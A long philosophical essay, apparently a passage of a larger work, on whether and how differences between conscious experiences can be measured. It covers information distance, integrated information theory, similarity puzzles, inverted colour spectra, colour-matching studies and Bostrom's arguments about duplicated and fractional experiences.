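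KL divergence handles arbitrary units better, because converting volts to millivolts doesn't change it, but it still depends on how detailed the description is. Merging outcomes can only lower the divergence or leave it the same, so a description of every cell will usually give a larger result than a description of what the woman says.

The commenter treats two things as the same if nobody can distinguish them in any way, and notes that the argument "assumes computational functionalism". Someone who thinks that two systems could behave identically and feel different has no reason to accept the argument. Even a functionalist would need a further assumption, because functionalism implies that the same computation gives the same experience, but not that experiences are twice as different when policies diverge twice as much.

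### The shortest conversion program

The distance between two records can also be defined without probabilities, as the amount of information needed to turn one into the other. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) defines the distance between two strings of 0s and 1s, x and y, as the length of the shortest program that turns either one into the other. Let K(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Bennett and colleagues prove that the distance is the larger of K(y|x) and K(x|y), apart from a comparatively small term.

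A single program can often turn each of two strings into the other. For example, 0110 and 1100 differ in the first and third digits, so the instruction "flip the first and third digits" works in both directions. In psychology, *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* uses program length to measure how far apart two items are, on the grounds that turning one thing into a very different thing should take a complicated program.

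Information distance handles some pictures much better than comparing pixels does. A black-and-white photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, but their information distance is small because a very short program can swap black and white. The cat video and its copy shifted by one pixel are also close, because the program needs only the new column at the edge and an instruction to shift the picture.

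The length of the shortest program that turns one image into another is a poor measure of how different they look when the images contain random noise. A frame of television static with 1,000 × 1,000 black or white pixels contains about a million random bits, and a program that turns it into another such frame has to specify about that many. Two frames of static are therefore about a million bits apart, though they look alike, while simple cartoons of a man and a cat might be only a few thousand bits apart.

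Videos that look very different can also be close in information distance. If the experimenter encrypts the cat video with a 128-bit key, the result looks like static, but a short program containing the key can convert it back. Bennett and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, information distance is never larger than any other distance in a broad class of computable ones, so it reflects every similarity those distances can measure, including many that no viewer could see.

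The measure has a different problem when applied to the two runs, because Bennett and colleagues don't count how long the conversion takes. Given the record of the cat run, a program could read off the starting state s(0), take the man's video, and run the simulation again with the rule F to produce the whole record of the man run. So the distance between the two records can't be much larger than the length of F plus the information needed to supply the man's video. Everything the woman thinks and feels in response adds almost nothing to the distance, because F already determines it from s(0) and the video.

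The same applies to two runs of the cat video with different seeds. She might watch happily in one and spend most of the other worrying about her phone call. If the simulation generates its noise from a 64-bit seed, a program containing F and the other seed can convert one record into the other. If the noise came from a physical source, the program would have to contain every random bit that it couldn't recover from the records. The distance could then be enormous, even though her two minutes might feel exactly the same with either source of noise.

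Information distance depends least on arbitrary choices. Changing the programming language changes the distance by at most a fixed amount, whichever strings are compared, though for short strings that amount might be most of the distance. Nobody can calculate the distance exactly, because there is no general way to rule out a shorter program.

The experimenter could instead apply the measure to a summary of what the simulated person experiences, in which every pattern of static is described as "static". But writing the summary would require knowing which differences the person feels, which is what the experimenter was using the measure to find out.

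### Perceptual structures in integrated information theory

In integrated information theory (IIT), a difference between experiences is a difference in cause-effect structure. The theory implies that an ordinary computer has no structure rich enough to compare, so IIT's measures apply more naturally to a living woman watching the two videos. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) work out how much of the structure is due to a stimulus.

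They start with a group of units in some state. Let p be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q its average probability over all possible stimuli. The triggering coefficient is:

t = log₂(p / q) / log₂(1 / q)

If p is 1/2 and q is 1/4, then t is 1/2. If the stimulus guarantees the state, t is 1, and if it doesn't make the state more likely, t is 0. While the living woman watches the man, groups that respond to faces should have a high coefficient, and groups involved in her hunger should have one near 0.

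Multiplying each part of the cause-effect structure by its coefficient gives what Mayner and colleagues call the perceptual structure, the portion of the experience that the stimulus triggered. Unlike Euclidean and cosine distance, this gives the experimenter a principled way to separate the video from the background. It doesn't settle whether the background should count towards the difference. The experimenter also has to choose the delay at which to look for the stimulus's effects, and how likely to treat each possible stimulus. Mayner and colleagues treat all possible stimuli as equally likely, and nearly all possible pictures on a screen look like random static. If q is 1 in a million, a video that produces the state only half the time gets a coefficient of 0.95.

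These ideas were tested on two small systems, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that are on or off. Eight units copy the stimulus, four each detect patterns across five neighbouring units, and the last turns on if any of those four does. B1 responds to two or three adjacent "on" units with "off" units around them (01110, 01100 and 00110), while B2 responds to 01110 and 00100. In one example, a stimulus containing 01110 switched on B1's last unit with a coefficient of 0.83.

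When Mayner and colleagues showed both systems a stimulus containing 01110, all 13 units went into the same states in each, so any distance between the two patterns of activity would be 0. But the cause-effect structures differed, because B1's detectors would also have responded to 01100 and B2's to 00100. According to IIT, systems with these structures would have different experiences.

This affects comparisons between two people more than between two viewings by one person. As long as the woman's brain keeps the same connections, the same state gives the same structure, so a distance based on activity won't miss a difference for this reason, though it may still get the size of the difference wrong.

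Mayner and colleagues define the perceptual differentiation of a sequence of stimuli as the sum of the values of all the parts of the perceptual structures that the sequence triggers, with each part counted once at its highest value. Suppose the man's video triggers parts a, b and c, with values of 2, 1 and 3, and the cat's video triggers c and d, with values of 3 and 4. The perceptual differentiation is 6 for the man and 7 for the cat.

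These totals measure how rich and varied each minute is, but not how different the minutes are from each other. Two videos could both score 6 and trigger no parts in common. To measure the difference between videos, an experimenter could define a new measure that adds up the parts only one video triggers, which here gives 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. Mayner and colleagues leave open how best to measure the diversity of a set of structures, and say there may be no uniquely correct measure of differentiation.

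Perceptual differentiation handles static much better than information distance does. Static varies enormously from frame to frame, but it triggers little beyond a sense of flickering space and perhaps the idea of noise. This fits earlier brain-scan results that Mayner and colleagues describe, in which activity in the cortex varied more during a film than during static, and more when the film played in order than when it was scrambled.

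Those scans measured activity, since nobody can calculate the structures in a brain. Even for 13 units, Mayner and colleagues calculated only a sample of the parts. With every unit off, B1's sample contained 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. Mayner and colleagues accept activity as a substitute if researchers choose the right part of the brain and the right scale, but warn that too fine or too coarse a scale could give misleading results. IIT has a rule for choosing the scale, but nobody can apply it to a brain, so researchers have to guess.

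### Experience spaces

An earlier version of the theory, IIT 3.0, does include a formula for the distance between two experiences. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, rewrite the theory as a map from physical systems to "experience spaces". Each point in such a space is a possible experience. Every experience must have an intensity that can be scaled up or down, and every pair of experiences must have a distance between them.

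IIT 3.0 bases its distances on the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of probabilities as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. For two units that can each be 0 or 1, states 00 and 11 are a distance of 2 apart because both units differ. If one pile is entirely at 00 and the other entirely at 11, the work is 1 × 2 = 2. If the second pile is half at 00 and half at 11, only half the earth has to move, so the work is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

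The theory then multiplies this distance by an intensity. If x and y describe the form of two basic components of experience, and r and s are their intensities, Kleiner and Tull give the distance from the first to the second as:

r × (distance from x to y)

With intensities of 2 and 3 and a distance of 1 between the forms, the formula gives 2 in one direction and 3 in the other. If the forms are identical, it gives 0 however much the intensities differ, so it wouldn't distinguish a mild version of a component from a severe one, just as cosine distance doesn't distinguish the toothaches. The formula isn't a metric, and Kleiner and Tull don't require it to be one. IIT 3.0 mainly uses it to calculate how much a cut changes a system, so there is little reason to expect it to measure felt differences well.

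Kleiner and Tull accept the criticism that the distances in IIT are partly arbitrary, and that different choices lead to different conclusions about the quality and amount of experience. They suggest that the distance between two experiences should reflect how similar they seem to the person who has them. They think this is already feasible for colours.

This would make the woman's sense of similarity the standard for the formula, so a distance that ignored the severity of a toothache would be wrong. It could also allow for the asymmetries that Tversky found, since distances in an experience space can differ by direction. But the experimenter would still have to find out how similar her experiences are. She can't directly compare two minutes from separate runs, so the experimenter would need a rule for placing each run in the space, and would have to test that rule on experiences that she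 can compare.

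## What a distance between experiences could leave out

Suppose the experimenter finds a formula that agrees with the woman's own comparisons of short clips, and the formula gives a distance of 7 between her minute with the man and her minute with the cat. Philosophers have several reasons to doubt that this number would describe her experience, and most of those reasons apply no matter which formula is used.

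### Distances that nobody feels

*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) distinguishes structures that merely describe experience from structures that belong to it. A structure is a set of things together with relations or functions on them. For example, a metric space is a set of points with a function that gives the distance between each pair. A structure describes experience if it is about aspects of experience, such as colour qualities, and obeys its own axioms. This requirement is weak, since a colour map that meets it would still do so if every distance were doubled.

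For a structure to be *of* experience, Kleiner and Ludwig require two things:

1. Everything the structure relates is an aspect of experience.
2. For each of its relations or functions, there is a further aspect of experience that changes in exactly those cases where the relation or function stops holding.

Relative similarity meets both conditions. Suppose the woman sees a red, an orange and a blue chip together, and the orange chip looks more similar to the red one than the blue chip does. If the orange and blue chips swap colours, their order of similarity to red reverses, and she experiences the change. If the blue chip turns green and the orange one turns pink, the order stays the same, and so does her sense of it. The order and the felt relative similarity always change together, so the order is a structure of her experience.

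A distance fails, according to Kleiner and Ludwig, for two reasons. A metric's values are real numbers, which mathematicians construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in experience seems to correspond to those. This reason is easy to avoid, because a distance could instead count the steps between two colours in an ordering, which gives whole numbers. (Their version of the count isn't always a metric. If orange and purple are equally similar to red, the ordering doesn't connect them, so they are infinitely far apart, although both are a finite distance from green.)

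The second reason is harder to avoid. A distance of 4 belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience consists in two colours being exactly 4 apart. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that such an aspect exists, and they seem to be right. Orange looks closer to red than blue does, but it doesn't look any particular number of steps away from red.

Under Kleiner and Ludwig's definition, even a rough ordering of whole minutes, without distances, would not be a structure of the woman's experience unless she somehow had the minutes in mind together. She can experience the relation between three chips because she sees them together, but no experience of hers contains both the minute with the man and the minute with the cat. *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* separates relations that people find within one experience, such as their experience of space, from the similarity relation that structures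 the whole range of possible experiences. Two people's toothaches can be alike although nobody feels both, so a similarity that fails Kleiner and Ludwig's definition may still be real.

A common reply is that good measures often capture more than people feel. People feel that bathwater is warmer or cooler, not that it is 38 degrees, and they don't object to thermometers for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because a thermometer measures the water, which has a temperature whether or not anyone touches it, while a distance between experiences measures only the experiences themselves.

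The reply works better if the number only summarises comparisons, as it does in difference scaling. If that method makes one gap between clips of the cat twice as large as another, the ratio reflects a pattern in the woman's comparisons, and she doesn't have to feel that one gap is twice the other.

### Steps too small to notice

A metric gives a distance of zero to identical items and to no others, so two experiences can be at distance zero only if they feel exactly the same. The obvious test, whether the woman can tell them apart, leads to a contradiction.

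Take three lamps with brightnesses of 100, 101 and 102, and suppose that she can only just detect a 2% difference. Lamp A matches lamp B, and B matches C, but A and C look different. If matching pairs have a distance of zero, then:

- d(A, B) = 0
- d(B, C) = 0
- d(A, C) > 0

But a direct route can't be longer than a detour, so d(A, C) can be at most 0 + 0 = 0. Anyone who insists on the two zeros has to say that A and C also feel the same. By the same reasoning, if the man faded into the cat so gradually that she could never tell one frame from the next, the man and the cat would be zero apart.

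Nelson Goodman's solution in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) was to count two qualities as identical only if they match exactly the same other qualities. C matches B but not A, so A and B differ, even though the woman can't tell them apart side by side. The experimenter could put the lamps at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line and assume that she notices only differences larger than 1. The distances between them would be 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, which satisfy all the rules. Kanai and Ma similarly count two computational states as the same only if they respond alike to every possible test.

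The drawback of this repair is that it implies two experiences can differ even when the person who has them finds no difference between them. Some philosophers think this makes no sense for experience, because if the lamps *seem* the same, nothing is left to be different.

Another repair treats matching as a matter of probability. Suppose neighbouring lamps have a d′ of 0.5, so the woman picks the brighter one 64% of the time. A and C then have a d′ of 1, and she is right 76% of the time. If two lamps count as matching when she is right less than 70% of the time, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. This isn't a contradiction, because none of the distances is zero. However, the distance then goes back to measuring how easily she can tell the lamps apart.

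The philosopher Diana Raffman has questioned whether the puzzle arises. The middle lamp, B, may look slightly different beside A than beside C. In that case there are two experiences of B, and the three comparisons don't form a triangle. The zero distances can then stand, but the experimenter can't safely combine separate comparisons into one map.

This matters little for the man and the cat, whose difference is far above any threshold, but it matters more for the cat video and its copy shifted by one pixel. On Goodman's approach, those two might feel slightly different to the woman even though she can't tell them apart.

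### Alike in what respect?

Goodman raised a more damaging problem in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He asks which bags at an airport are most alike. An onlooker might compare their shapes and colours, the pilot might compare their weights, and a passenger might compare their destinations and owners. The question has no answer until someone says which of these properties matters.

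Counting shared properties doesn't help unless someone first decides which properties to count. Suppose we have the man speaking, another man singing, and the cat, and we treat belonging to any group of them as a property. The speaker and the singer share two properties, because they both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. The speaker and the cat also share two, for the same reason. In any collection, every pair shares the same number of these properties, so if every property counts equally, everything is equally similar to everything else.

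The two videos differ in sound, meaning, movement and emotion, and nothing obvious fixes how much each should count. Here are invented differences, from 0 to 10, between the woman's experience of the man talking about his garden and her experience of three other clips:

| Compared with | Sound | Meaning | Movement | Emotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat playing | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
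| The same man speaking at a funeral | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| The same man talking about his roses | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

With equal weights, the cat is furthest from the original. If emotion counts three times as much as anything else, the total is 32 for the cat and 36 for the funeral. The order reverses when emotion counts about 2.3 times as much. Someone who cares mainly about how people feel might well choose a weight above that, and someone who studies vision might choose one below it.

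The experimenter could report all four numbers without a total, which loses no information and still settles some comparisons. The cat is at least as far from the original as the roses are in every column, so it comes out further away under any positive weights, and so does the funeral. Only the order of the cat and the funeral depends on the weights. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Kleiner and Ludwig accept the same kind of structure for colours.

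A partial order ranks fewer pairs as the number of columns grows. If the columns were unrelated, the chance that one of two clips was further away in every column would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ for k columns. That is 1 in 8 for four columns, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in 134 million for the 28 dimensions that Bockes and colleagues found in one-second videos. Real differences tend to be correlated, so the true chances would be higher, but a very detailed description would probably still leave most pairs unranked.

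The weights could also come from the woman's own overall ratings, which would show how much sound and emotion matter to her, at least on that day and for the question she was asked. This would give a single number again, but that number would partly describe what she cares about.

These replies are enough to defend an ordinary use of "very different". People who call the man and the cat very different are usually comparing the cat with something like another clip of the same man, and the cat is further away than that clip is in nearly every respect. But the replies don't establish that the cat is further from the garden talk than the funeral is.

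### The same distances with different colours

Even a perfect table of distances between experiences might leave out what each experience is like. John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are swapped, so that a tomato looks to one the way fresh grass looks to the other. Both call the tomato red, because each learned the word by looking at things like tomatoes.

Suppose nine hues are evenly spaced around a circle, and the distance between two of them is the number of steps along the shorter way round. If another person's experiences are all rotated by four places, every distance stays the same, so nobody could detect the rotation from the distances.

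This matters little when comparing the woman's two runs. If her colours are rotated, they are rotated during both videos, so the distance between her experiences of the man and the cat stays the same. But the table leaves out how either minute felt, because someone could know every distance between her experiences without knowing what any of them was like.

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to establish whether two people both have it. How red looks may be such an aspect, whereas people can easily discuss relations between colours. The abstract of World Wide's talk *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language* concludes, more strictly, that only what stays the same under every symmetry of a quality space has a definite meaning across people. On the ring of nine hues, "four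 steps apart" would have such a meaning, but "red" would not.

Neurophenomenal structuralism is the main attempt to show that distances between experiences leave nothing out. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* sets out its two basic claims. The first is that a shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other shade, which goes further than Tsuchiya's idea of identifying colours by their relations. The second is that these relations correspond systematically to relations between brain states.

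A structuralist can answer Locke's case in two ways. One answer is that real colours don't form an even circle. Yellows look lighter than blues, for example, so rotating someone's colours would change how she compared them. The other would apply even to a perfect circle. If an experience just is its place among other experiences, two people whose experiences have all the same relations have the same experiences. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (2022) uses this theory to reject inverted spectra altogether.

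Anyone who thinks red has a quality of its own will feel that the second answer changes the subject. The philosopher Kristjan Loorits once defended a structural account of such qualities as a solution to the hard problem of why brain processes come with experience at all. According to Closer to Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism*, he later concluded that a hard problem remains, because even if the qualities are really relations, we would still need to explain why people experience them without noticing the relations.

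Structuralism also implies that each experience depends on all the others, as the philosopher Holger Lyre says in Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026). Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that if two people see red differently, every other colour's relation to red differs between them, so they see every other colour differently too. A simulation that got one taste slightly wrong might then, strictly speaking, get every experience slightly wrong. A structuralist could reply that most of these errors would be tiny, but would need some measure of distance between whole structures to support that claim.

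### Matching colours without labels

Researchers who compare two people's colour judgements usually assume that the same light gives both people corresponding experiences. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?* by removing the labels and having a computer match one set of colours to another using only the distances between colours within each set.

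With three colours the matching is easy. Suppose one person's distances are 1 between red and orange, 4 between orange and blue, and 5 between red and blue. Another person's colours have only the labels X, Y and Z, and the distances are 5 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 4 between X and Z. Red must be Y, because it belongs to both the closest and the furthest pair. Orange is then Z, and blue is X. The computer scores each possible matching by adding up the squared differences between corresponding distances:

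- X = blue, Y = red, Z = orange: 0² + 0² + 0² = 0
- X = red, Y = orange, Z = blue: (1 − 5)² + (4 − 1)² + (5 − 4)² = 26

Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which works on the same principle but allows partial matches, so a colour might correspond to red with a probability of 0.7 and to pink with 0.3. Their 93 colours can be matched one to one in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways, too many for a computer to try, so they ran the search from 200 starting points and kept the best result.

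The judgements came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, most of them probably with difficulty telling red from green. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so the researchers combined people into random groups of 128 and compared the groups, repeating this 20 times for each kind of comparison. The table shows how often the correct colour was the computer's best match, or among its best three or five:

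| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary comparison would have missed much of the failure in the third row. In one pair of groups, the typical and colour-blind distances had a correlation of 0.66, high enough that many researchers would call them fairly similar. But reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical group, which was probably enough to prevent the matching.

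Matching colours by their distances alone depends on the colours being unevenly arranged. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove that if a set of distances has a symmetry, no method that uses only those distances can tell the true matching from the symmetrical one. In their simulated data for an even ring of nine hues, searching 64 times as long hardly improved the matches. With real people's judgements of nine evenly spaced hues, a long enough search found the correct matching every time.

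People's colour judgements are uneven around the hue circle. Rotating the hues scored 0.26 for these judgements, where 0 is a perfect fit, but at most 0.003 under a standard colour model in which hues form an even circle. This supports the structuralist's first answer to Locke. If someone's colours were rotated, and her judgements followed her experiences, the best matching would pair her red with someone else's green.

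The study counts against one kind of inversion, at least between whole groups of people. It can't rule out a group whose colour experiences are all unfamiliar to everyone else but relate to one another in the usual way. *Inverting qualia with group theory* quotes a passage in which Chalmers imagines a twin who is physically identical to him but has blue experiences where he has red ones. The study can't rule out this case either, because two people with identical brains would give identical ratings. Chalmers uses the twin to argue about what is conceivable, and his argument about silicon chips suggests that he doesn't expect such a twin to exist.

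Kawakita and colleagues treat a successful matching as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not as proof that they do. One of their reasons is that the method also matched people's colour similarities with those of a language model, GPT-4, in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They do not conclude that language models see colours.

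### A simulation and its original

The simulated woman could make all 4,371 comparisons herself, which would take about 12 hours at ten seconds each. The experimenter could then match her colours with the living woman's. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals reliably takes more than 4,000 judgements from each, so 4,371 would be enough.

But we would know the result in advance, because an accurate simulation gives the same answers as the living woman whether or not it has experiences. If the answers didn't match, that would only show that something was wrong with the simulation, perhaps in its model of the retina.

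Comparing brain activity has the same problem. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes a study of 15 people in which researchers used patterns from other people's brains to tell what colour a person was looking at. Andreas Bartels, one of the researchers, says this can't show how it feels to see red. The simulated neurons would show the living woman's patterns because the programmers made them do so.

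A structuralist can say more, but *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* requires that the brain's structure also shape what a person reports. Otherwise the resemblance could be an accident, like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. In the simulation, the activity that represents red and orange does shape what the woman says about them. So if she has experiences at all, a structuralist has good reason to think that her experience of red is the same as the living woman's. This doesn't settle whether she has any, because relations between experiences only help to identify experiences that exist.

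Matching can also hide differences in strength. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) applies the same technique to ratings of how videos make viewers feel, which are much closer to the man and the cat than patches of colour are. Before matching, it adjusts the two sets of similarities to remove differences in overall scale. This is sensible if people just use rating scales differently. But if every feeling in one viewer were half as strong as in another, the adjustment would probably remove that difference too.

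### Checking a measure against reports

Every method so far relies at some point on what people say or choose. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* states the assumption this requires, that similarity ratings reflect the structure of experience under normal conditions. Researchers compare the brain with behaviour, which stands in for the experience.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know their own experience well enough for this. In the 1950s many Americans said they dreamed in black and white, whereas people before and since have mostly reported colour. Schwitzgebel thinks black-and-white films more likely changed people's opinions about their dreams than the dreams themselves. He also argues that people are wrong about experiences they are having right now. Many believe they see the whole scene in front of them clearly, and are surprised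 by how little detail they can make out away from the centre.

If he is right, the woman might be wrong about how different her two minutes were, and asking her a thousand times would make the measurement more precise without correcting the mistake. Comparisons may be more reliable than descriptions, though. Infobae reports that people with alexithymia, who have trouble expressing their emotions, could still distinguish shades of feeling while watching videos.

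Daniel Dennett's doubts go further. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he describes two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy the coffee they have tasted for years. One says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed, while the other says the taste has changed but his standards have not. Dennett argues that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right. The woman would face the same difficulty after watching the cat video twice. If she rates the second minute as duller, she may have had a duller experience, or she may have judged the same experience more harshly.

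Schwitzgebel thinks that there is a fact about what people experience and that they often get it wrong. Dennett concludes that there are no private qualities of the kind the tasters seem to be arguing about. On his view, a measure that captured everything the woman noticed, said, remembered and was inclined to do would leave nothing out. The experimenter would still have to choose among many real differences in her reactions.

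The best reply to both comes from the history of the thermometer, as Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers assumed that a liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter. Nobody could check this without a reliable thermometer, and different liquids gave different readings between the same two fixed points. Scientists started from rough sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with them, and then used the instruments to correct the sensations. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers by testing which kind agreed best with others of its own kind. Later theories of heat gave the scale a firmer basis.

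Researchers could refine measures of experience in the same way. They could start with comparisons that hardly anyone disputes, such as two clips of the same cat being closer than the man and the cat, and discard any formula that gets these wrong. The remaining formulas could then help identify unreliable answers. If the woman calls two clips very different only when she sees them in one order, and every remaining formula puts them close together, the order probably explains her answer.

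Colour research has made a lot of progress by this route, but smell has been harder. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged smells in a prism with six basic smells at its corners, which he chose partly from descriptions that he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. Later researchers used far better methods, but they still disagree about how many dimensions smell has. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* adds that years of work comparing conscious with unconscious perception have not produced measures that agree either, and recommends studying the relations between experiences instead.

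Scientists could also test temperature scales against many things besides the feeling of warmth, because heat melts ice, expands gases and drives engines. Measures of experience mostly lack such independent checks. A theory of consciousness could provide one if it predicted distances between experiences without being fitted to people's ratings. But Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, cites a list of 39 theories and knows of only two that define a space of experiences, one of them integrated information theory. Neither has an established link yet to the spaces that come from people's judgements.

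Until one does, agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ratings, odd-one-out choices and a formula fitted to both all put the man and the cat far apart. All three depend on the woman's answers, so if she is wrong about what she sees at the edges of her vision, all three could contain the same mistake.

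## What depends on the size of the difference

Even an imperfect measure could be worth having if something important depends on how different two experiences are. Some philosophers think the number of experiences in the world depends on which of them are exactly alike. Others think an experience is worth less when many similar ones already exist.

### One experience or two

Suppose the experimenter runs the simulation on two identical computers at once, with the same starting state, random seed and cat video. The trajectories match at every step. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are then two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second, on which a single experience has two physical bases, Unification. The number of people is a separate question, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might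 share one experience.

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing out what would follow if it were false. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification the copy would add no pain, so anyone who judged actions only by the pleasure and pain they cause would have no reason to object. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the evidence suggests. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so every possible pain would exist whatever we did, and nobody could ever cause one. (Duplication leaves a difficulty too, because adding one pain to infinitely many doesn't make the total any larger.)

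He also argues that Unification would weaken the evidence from our measurements if the universe is infinite. Astronomers measure the temperature of the universe's background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. Our reading is still good evidence, because if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers will get 2.7 than 3.1. But under Unification, identical experiences count only once, however many observers have them. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be just as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so our reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

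Unification also implies that your brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been through.

These arguments show that Unification has consequences that are hard to accept, but not quite that it is false. Bostrom answers that the consequences help give the question its content, since without them it might be merely verbal. He found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who also wrote the story about impulse cartridges. Zuboff imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Someone swaps matter between them piece by piece until they have changed places. You never seem to move across the table, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

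### From one pixel to a different video

Under Duplication, the two computers have two experiences whatever they show. Under Unification, the number depends on what is on the second screen:

| Second computer's video | Unification | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| The same cat video | One | Two |
| One pixel changed, with no effect on any simulated cell | One | Two |
| One pixel changed, affecting some cells but nothing she feels | One or two | Two |
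| One pixel changed, so that she sees a faint speck | Two | Two |
| The man speaking | Two | Two |

The uncertain case depends on what must be identical for two computations to produce a single experience. If the computations themselves must be identical, one experience becomes two as soon as a relevant cell behaves differently. If they only have to feel the same, this happens at the first felt difference.

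The experimenter can't find that point by asking whether the simulated person can tell the two videos apart. As with the three lamps, she can be unable to tell each video in a series from the next, yet easily tell the first from the last. If experiences she can't tell apart were always identical, the first and last videos would give her the same experience.

Unification therefore only requires an exact test of whether the distance is zero. A faint speck adds a whole experience, just as swapping the cat for the man does. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill describes an odd result of combining Unification with the idea that more wellbeing is always better. An exact copy of a blissful experience would add nothing, but a copy with one background object in a slightly different shade would add as much as the original. The best possible future would then contain a huge number of lives that differed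 only in unimportant details.

A graded measure can remove the jump. Kusano and colleagues use spread as an effective number of distinguishable items. For two experiences at distance d, the spread is 2 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 1 at distance 0, about 1.005 at distance 0.01, and almost 2 at distance 7. But if we count agonies this way, Bostrom's problem about copying pain returns. A second person's agony at distance 0.01 from the first person's would add only about 0.005 of an agony, so torturing the second person would hardly matter. Spread is a reasonable measure of the variety in a set of experiences, but a poor way to count them.

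A defender of Unification could instead apply it to parts of experiences. Two runs whose videos differ by a speck would then share all of their experience except the speck, and they would share gradually less as the videos became less alike.

*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) describes cases with a similar structure but does not defend Unification. In one, two alien brains share a little tissue and a single experience, the faint sound of a distant motor, while each has a million experiences of its own. In another, the brains share a million experiences, but only one experiences a green dot and only the other a red dot. The first case looks like two subjects and the second like one slightly divided subject. If the brains slowly fused, some intermediate stages would have no definite whole number of subjects.

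Applying this to the two computers would require a way to divide an experience into parts. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that there seems to be no single right way to do that.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom also argues that there can be a fraction of an experience, but his fractions don't depend on how alike two experiences are. He imagines a computer made of copper wires running a simulated mind. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and divides the other components the same way. There are now two computers running the same program.

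Imagining a line down the middle of the wires would not create a second computer, because if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. Once the insulation is in place, the two halves could respond independently to different inputs, so Bostrom thinks the second experience begins then.

If someone insulates the components a few at a time, larger and larger pieces of the experience come to exist twice. Duplicating a single logic gate doesn't duplicate any piece of the experience, because an experience depends on very many gates. This gradual change doesn't require fractional copies, since each piece exists either once or twice.

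Bostrom gets fractions from computers with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time. The chance of 1,000 correct outputs in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Imagine that, by extreme luck, such a computer goes through every state of the cat run without an error. Now imagine other lucky computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose gates give purely random outputs.

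A perfectly reliable computer runs the program, and a purely random one only imitates it by chance. The experience has to disappear somewhere between them. It can't disappear piece by piece, because all the gates are equally unreliable, and a sudden cut-off at a particular error rate seems arbitrary. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so a computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly the same as a whole one. He says 0.3 units of a pain is less pain than 1 unit in the same sense that one person's pain is less than two people's.

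If he is right, even a perfect measure of how experiences feel would miss differences in quantity, because it would put 0.85 of the cat minute at distance zero from a whole one. His view would also weaken Chalmers's argument that experience would survive the replacement of neurons with chips. That argument relies on the absurdity of a dramatic change that the person can't notice, but if only the quantity of experience faded, there would be no change in feel to notice.

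The argument assumes that unreliability matters even in a run where nothing goes wrong. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that experience depends only on the activity that actually occurs can reject this assumption, because the gates in the lucky computer do the same things as reliable gates. One could also say there is no definite answer to whether the lucky computer runs the program. Bostrom thinks fractions could then make our idea of a mind more precise.

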